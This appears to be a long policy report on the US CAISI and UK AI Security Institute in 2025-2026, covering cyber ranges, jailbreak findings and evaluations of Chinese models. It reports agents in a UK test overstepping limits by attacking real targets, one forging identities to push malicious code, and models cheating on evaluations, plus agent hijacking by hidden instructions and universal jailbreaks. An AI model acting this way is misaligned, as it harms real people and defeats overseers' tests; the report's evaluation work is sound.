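The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July. It contains more than 90 policy actions, according to the White House (2025). Its introduction argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits (reproduced in CNAS, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

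The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* divides the actions into three pillars:

1. Accelerate innovation, by removing regulations, encouraging open-weight models and getting companies and agencies to use more AI.
2. Build infrastructure, by speeding up permits for data centers, expanding the electricity grid and making more chips in the United States.
3. Lead in diplomacy and security, by exporting American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries and testing models for national security risks.

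The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) names NIST or CAISI in 25 tasks. They lead some and assist other agencies with the rest.

| Pillar | Subject | Tasks for NIST or CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Political content | Remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework; test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points |
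| Innovation | Adoption | Support sites where companies can try out AI under a regulator's eye; develop standards and measure productivity in fields such as health care; help create a financial market for computing power; invest in automated laboratories |
| Innovation | Evaluation | Write guidelines for agencies' own tests; develop the science of measuring AI; hold at least two meetings a year on evaluation; bring together the NIST AI Consortium |
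| Innovation | Understanding and control | Help the Pentagon's research agency DARPA study how models work, how to control them and how to make them resist attacks; help organize a hackathon to find flaws |
| Innovation | Secrets | Share intelligence on foreign frontier projects; help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders |
| Innovation | Courts | Consider turning a deepfake detection program into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic experts |
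| Infrastructure | Security | Help write standards for high-security data centers; help set up a center for sharing information on threats; help refine the Defense Department's AI frameworks; advise on an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies |
| Infrastructure | Incidents | Add AI to the standards and tools of incident response teams; advise security officials under revised federal response plans |
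| Diplomacy and security | National security | Test frontier models with their developers; test adversaries' systems for flaws and foreign influence; build and update the tests; recruit leading AI researchers |

Testing frontier models with their developers is the closest to the old institute's work. The tests cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because American models were the most capable, their dangers showed what adversaries would soon have. By that reasoning, testing American models is useful to the government even if it never wants to regulate them.

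The revision of the risk framework was partly symbolic. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. One of its Govern categories does call for a diverse workforce, so NIST could remove that language. But the 2020 act requires the framework to define fairness, which limits how far the administration can rewrite it without Congress.

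On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order on "woke AI" in government, which applied the plan's demand for objective language models to federal purchasing. A developer that wants federal contracts has more reason to care about that order than about the wording of a voluntary framework.

At least three of the 25 tasks had produced public results by late 2026. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, NIST issued guidance on testing AI systems, and in May 2026 NIST revived its consortium. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and invited new members, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

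The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it was unclear what the members had done. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups. Some of the old subjects remain under the new name, with one group working on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools.

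The plan sets almost no deadlines for NIST or CAISI, so it is hard to call most of the other tasks late. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) called Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to a hearing on the plan and asked what obstacles its recommendations might face.

### Was safety dropped or narrowed?

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming of the institute as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The task list supports part of this view. None of the 25 tasks mentions discrimination or privacy, and the plan does not replace the reporting duty that Trump had revoked, so developers can again choose not to tell the government about planned models.

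The plan is less dismissive of long-term risk than Carvao's view of the renaming suggests. It does not include loss of human control among the risks CAISI should test for. But it acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it calls for DARPA and CAISI to support research on interpretability and control. The stated purpose is to make AI dependable enough for defense and other uses where lives are at stake, but researchers worried about losing control of AI would want much of the same work.

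One day after the plan came out, Kratsios told an industry audience that Biden had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency", and that it should go "back to basics" and concentrate on standards and measurement (FedScoop, *Kratsios*). His remarks are the most direct support for the view that the administration wanted to drop safety, but the plan had just told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. Either Kratsios objected mainly to tests for more speculative dangers, or the White House had not settled how much testing it wanted NIST to do.

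Others thought the work had continued with a narrower focus. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" under a new name. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the section on national security tests first among the parts of the plan that the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, welcomed. He also warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

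This reading fits the task list better. About half of the 25 tasks concern dangerous abilities, security or the response to failures, and CAISI leads the tests of frontier models. The plan also encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which could eventually give NIST's methods legal weight. But its strictest safety measure applies to biology laboratories, not AI developers. Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on promises.

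The administration also gave the center work that has little to do with safety, such as tracking foreign competition and opposing foreign rules, so "narrowed" understates how much its purpose changed. Tech Policy Press published a harsher criticism of the center's international role, saying that the center was interested "in capture" and not in collaboration. The United States nevertheless stayed in the international network of institutes and kept developing tests with it.

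The administration assigned all this work to an agency whose research budget it was trying to cut by 17 percent. It also asked the agency to recruit leading AI researchers, whom private companies could pay far more. The administration did not specify what would happen if CAISI found that an American model could help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI could tell the developer and other agencies, but the plan gave no one the power to delay the model's release.

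## February 2025 to December 2026: The UK AI Security Institute

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Three days earlier, neither Britain nor the United States had signed the Paris summit's declaration.

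### What the new name changed

In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that the institute's name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had wanted the institute to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

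Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent. He was mostly right, except about bias. His statement to Parliament, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), kept risks "from the models themselves" in the remit, while the American center's later list of duties omitted them. UK AISI also continued to study some social effects, including whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter users or disclose that they are AI when asked.

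The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, was "deeply concerned" by the change. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to UK AISI's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into military use. The government responded to concerns about bias by saying that equality law already applies to AI. But regulators usually enforce such laws after a system is in use, while UK AISI can examine a model before its release.

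### Growth first, legislation later

The government presented safety as a condition for growth. It opened its statement on the renaming with a plan to create "prosperity and wealth" through AI, then argued that this was impossible without reducing the risks (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told a parliamentary committee that her first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. By June 2026 the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

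In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won but did not introduce the bill. In July 2025, members of Parliament asked about statutory powers for the institute, and a minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Another minister gave much the same answer in October. In a debate that December, a speaker called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would introduce no AI bill in that session, and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)).

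The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative program, included a "regulating for growth" bill instead. The bill would let companies in any industry test new products in a controlled setting, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about compulsory assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but the question was about the small minority with those capabilities. Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a hiring tool, because the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but much less sense for a model that can break into computer networks by itself.

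### Staff, grants and software

UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the department. Responsibility for the institute moved to a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. That office also includes an AI Taskforce whose aims include using AI to boost growth (*AI to power change at the heart of government*).

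The move brought the institute's findings closer to the prime minister but put the testers in the same office as the people promoting AI. Jade Leung had already combined the two roles, serving as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

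In December 2025 the government said the institute had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* (2025)). Its researchers work on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, human influence, and methods for controlling AI systems that may not follow instructions.

The institute also pays for outside research. A £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. By February 2026, the larger Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen its first 60 projects.

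UK AISI's free testing software may reach more people than its reports do. Inspect, which it released in 2024, gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results. The institute later added software to isolate agents from other computers and search the long records of their actions. Because anyone can run the same test with the same settings, Inspect reduces the differences in method that distorted scores in the international network's first joint trial.

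UK AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, expanded its cooperation with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of only a few organizations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

### How a cyber range works

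In 2024, UK AISI mostly measured hacking ability with short puzzles, such as those it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute wanted something harder because the puzzles were unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid.

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services. In the early ranges, experts planted weaknesses that formed a chain from the entry point to a final goal. The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

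The testers give an AI agent tools, a goal and a starting point inside the network. The agent works without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up a set number of tokens. The testers ran the attack on The Last Ones ten times per model and counted a run as solved only if the agent completed the whole chain.

These early ranges had no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute also tests models with developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The results therefore show what an unrestricted model could do to a badly defended company, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

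Models can also reach a goal by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a successful run is not by itself evidence of skill.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones. Within eight months, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range on every attempt.

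| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
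| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5 three successes instead of two. The difference hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds half the time would solve three or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten runs. The December results are much clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs. It would have had less than about a 5 percent chance of doing so if its true success rate were below 78 percent.

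Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not deliberately add a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows systems.

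GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

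The institute also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This weakens the claim that the models completed an attack from beginning to end. But it does not fully explain their success, since they still had to defeat the internal defenses, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

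Other conditions also favored the attackers. No human or AI security team responded to the intrusion, one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The institute did not measure uplift, which is how much either model would help a human attacker.

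Zero Energy can no longer separate the best models, because a stronger model could score higher only by being faster or cheaper. UK AISI's other main measure of cyber ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert needs. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The new rate is nearly a sixfold increase per year, up from just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend.

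Criminals can modify open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so the institute tracks these models separately. In mid-2026 it found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### When agents left the test

In July 2026 the institute caused a security incident while comparing two ranges. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents had begun to act against real people and organizations.

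In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who reviews changes, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm, but the agents' actions had started three days earlier.

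The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and stressed that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended. But nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. General network security monitoring caught them, not a system for watching the test. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute could not determine when the agents understood that their targets were real.

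It promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and an outside review by METR, a private evaluation group. In September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Safeguards, replication and persuasion

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 models. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. But good safeguards had become harder to break. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Some of that improvement may not last, because in February 2026 the institute presented an automated method that could produce universal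 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The report also covered tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. The best models' success rate rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests were simplified and measured ability, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would try.

In a study of political persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025, the institute and its academic partners had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Personalizing the arguments had a smaller effect. Although the institute supposedly no longer works on misinformation, it and its partners also found that the methods that made models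 more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

UK AISI tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by leaving dangerous data out of their training. In October 2026 it reported that this worked, but that further training might restore the missing abilities.

### Influence without legal power

Developers have changed safeguards because of the institute's work. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in developers' models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The companies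 and the minister have reasons to praise the arrangement, but a company gains little by admitting that outsiders broke its safeguards.

None of these cases involved a canceled release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it later that month. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, and the institute's results supported that rating. The results became public about two weeks after the launch.

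The main objection is still that access depends on the developers' goodwill, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed. The US government has since asked to test models first. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, raised a different problem when she pointed out that the institute's tests had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that policy discussions were continuing.

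The institute's best defense is the depth of its access. It describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off a developer's filters. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. This is a good reason to keep the relationships with developers, but a weaker reason to leave them without the legal backing that the EU has given its own testers.

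In the same August 2026 interview, Narayan said the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary. A law that only required such testing could leave the institute's methods unchanged and remove developers' option to refuse, though a company could still keep its model out of Britain.

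## September 2025 to May 2026: CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models

The leading Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI could test them without their developers' consent. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate these models and publish the results. CAISI published three evaluations by May 2026 and several more that summer.

### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI released its evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. The three were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time. CAISI compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

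CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private. It had built the private ones with universities and federal agencies. Private tests are better evidence of skill because a public test's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data.

Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and by the most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 percent more. In December, CAISI published the following scores, in percent, together with results for a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking:

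| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
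| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the September report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a fair description of GPT-5's lead and of the hacking results. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of these eight tests and beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have chosen DeepSeek for its abilities.

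The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

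R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An expert might still get past the American safeguards, since UK AISI put more effort into its attacks and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The DeepSeek rates were still low, at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The difference in English was only about twofold.

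### Kimi K2 Thinking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's score was the same as V3.1's on Cybench but almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, a larger gain than CAISI's description suggests. Kimi also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

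For the political test, CAISI asked questions in four languages and measured what share of Communist Party talking points the answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only evaluation would have missed most of the censorship. These figures are not directly comparable with those from September because CAISI had expanded the set of questions.

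Despite its high score, Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Chinese models were still spreading fast. CAISI had reported in September that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, soon after the model's release. The report covered abilities and cost but, unlike the first one, gave no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or political narratives.

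| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
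| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Estimated overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI held out two of these tests from the public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The other test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen the tasks. V4 was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and 33 behind on the ARC tasks. It was 39 points behind on the hacking challenges, though CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. On the other six tests, V4 was never more than 7 points behind.

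### How CAISI measures a lag in months

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get from test scores to months, it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

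CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, which was 199 points ahead of V4, would succeed about 76 percent of the time.

CAISI then looks for when American models reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line was about eight months ahead.

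The margin of error in V4's score, plus or minus 28 points, makes little difference because it equals about two weeks of progress at the American frontier. The frontier rose from about 800 points with GPT-5 to 1260 with GPT-5.5 in about eight months, or roughly 57 points a month.

The choice of tests makes much more difference. By DeepSeek's published results, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and used tasks that DeepSeek could not easily have trained on.

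But eight months is an average over very uneven abilities. V4 equaled GPT-5.5 in one mathematics contest but got less than half its score on hacking, so a bank worried about hackers and a tutoring company would need different estimates. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, since all four scored at least 90 percent. Each domain has equal weight, so the ARC tasks, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, counted as much as all three mathematics tests together.

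### Were the comparisons fair?

CAISI's conclusions about cost depend heavily on which American model it chose for comparison. In 2025, it found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

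A careful buyer would choose a competitor this way, but other choices are just as defensible. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which scored similarly on AISI's short cyber tasks. At advertised prices, each task that both models reliably solved cost $0.28 with V4 and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

CAISI ran the Chinese models' weights on its own cloud servers, so its results may not apply to the services that the Chinese companies host themselves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese developer's model, explains this limitation most clearly. CAISI had not queried the developers' own services and warned that tests of them might give different results, especially on security.

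For the ability tests in that report, CAISI had the American models' outer filters switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For the security tests, it left those filters on and added none to the Chinese models, because customers would receive the models in this form. That comparison makes sense for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers. But the security tests measure the American filters as well as the models, and a company that hosts a Chinese model can add its own filters. The tests also understate the danger of deliberate misuse, because a criminal can remove a Chinese model's trained refusals.

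CAISI took reasonable care to compare the models fairly. It used the same agent software and token budgets for all of them, followed the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. For GLM-5.2, it used the developer's own mathematics prompt, without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Equal budgets can still favor one model. UK AISI said its tests probably understated open-weight models' performance slightly because it had not tuned its setup for them, and the same could be true of CAISI's tests.

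CAISI also ran its political tests on American models in September and December 2025. The tests measured only agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so they would not have detected bias toward an American party. They therefore fell far short of testing whether models were "objective", as the Trump administration demanded. CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 included no political results.

UK AISI's measurements broadly support CAISI's estimate of V4's lag. On 70 short cyber tasks, V4 performed like a closed model released five months earlier. On the practice network The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 and was not at the frontier even then. UK AISI works closely with CAISI but used its own tests, and these results cover only hacking. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months,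 according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

### Uses in Washington

The reports served both security and competitiveness. They warned companies that DeepSeek agents could be hijacked, putting company data at risk, and they gave American developers a government-backed argument against a cheaper rival. Lutnick used the first report for both purposes, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and praising American dominance.

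CAISI has an official duty to promote American AI, which gives it an obvious conflict of interest when it evaluates foreign models. The best evidence that CAISI resisted this conflict is that it published results that did not suit its department's message. After saying in 2025 that DeepSeek cost more than comparable American models, it reported in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 usually cost less. It also found that GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, so not all Chinese models shared the weakness of DeepSeek's 2025 models.

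The four newest evaluations of specific models on NIST's list of CAISI publications, which runs to December 2026, are all of Chinese models. The public therefore learned more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, which CAISI could test early only if their developers agreed.

Members of Congress valued these reports because they were public. The first gave new support to the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which Representative Darin LaHood backed. In June 2026, after reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to continue. Budd (2026) wrote that CAISI had shown "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones, and that its findings helped businesses and developers avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Hospitals, for example, could not use classified tests to choose a supplier,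 though such tests could inform the military.

Two House committees later relied on one of CAISI's findings when they jointly investigated why American companies use Chinese models. Their report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), named low prices, easy customization and near-frontier performance as the reasons. It also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI was instructed in June 2025 to look for backdoors, but none of its main findings on DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM-5.2 was about a backdoor.

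### The gap in late 2026

CAISI found a smaller lag in its later reports. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. It scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to build attacks on software flaws when CAISI had it work as an agent.

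Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. On The Last Ones, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so with 20 of them on average. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than usual.

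Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, went further and compared GLM-5.3's skill at building complete attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a competing product with stronger safeguards, so it had a commercial reason to publicize these findings.

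In independent tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The result is compatible with Anthropic's finding because the leading American models had also improved since Mythos Preview.

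In November the House committees concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The measurements support a gap of roughly four to seven months in hacking. The gap may have widened again in November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

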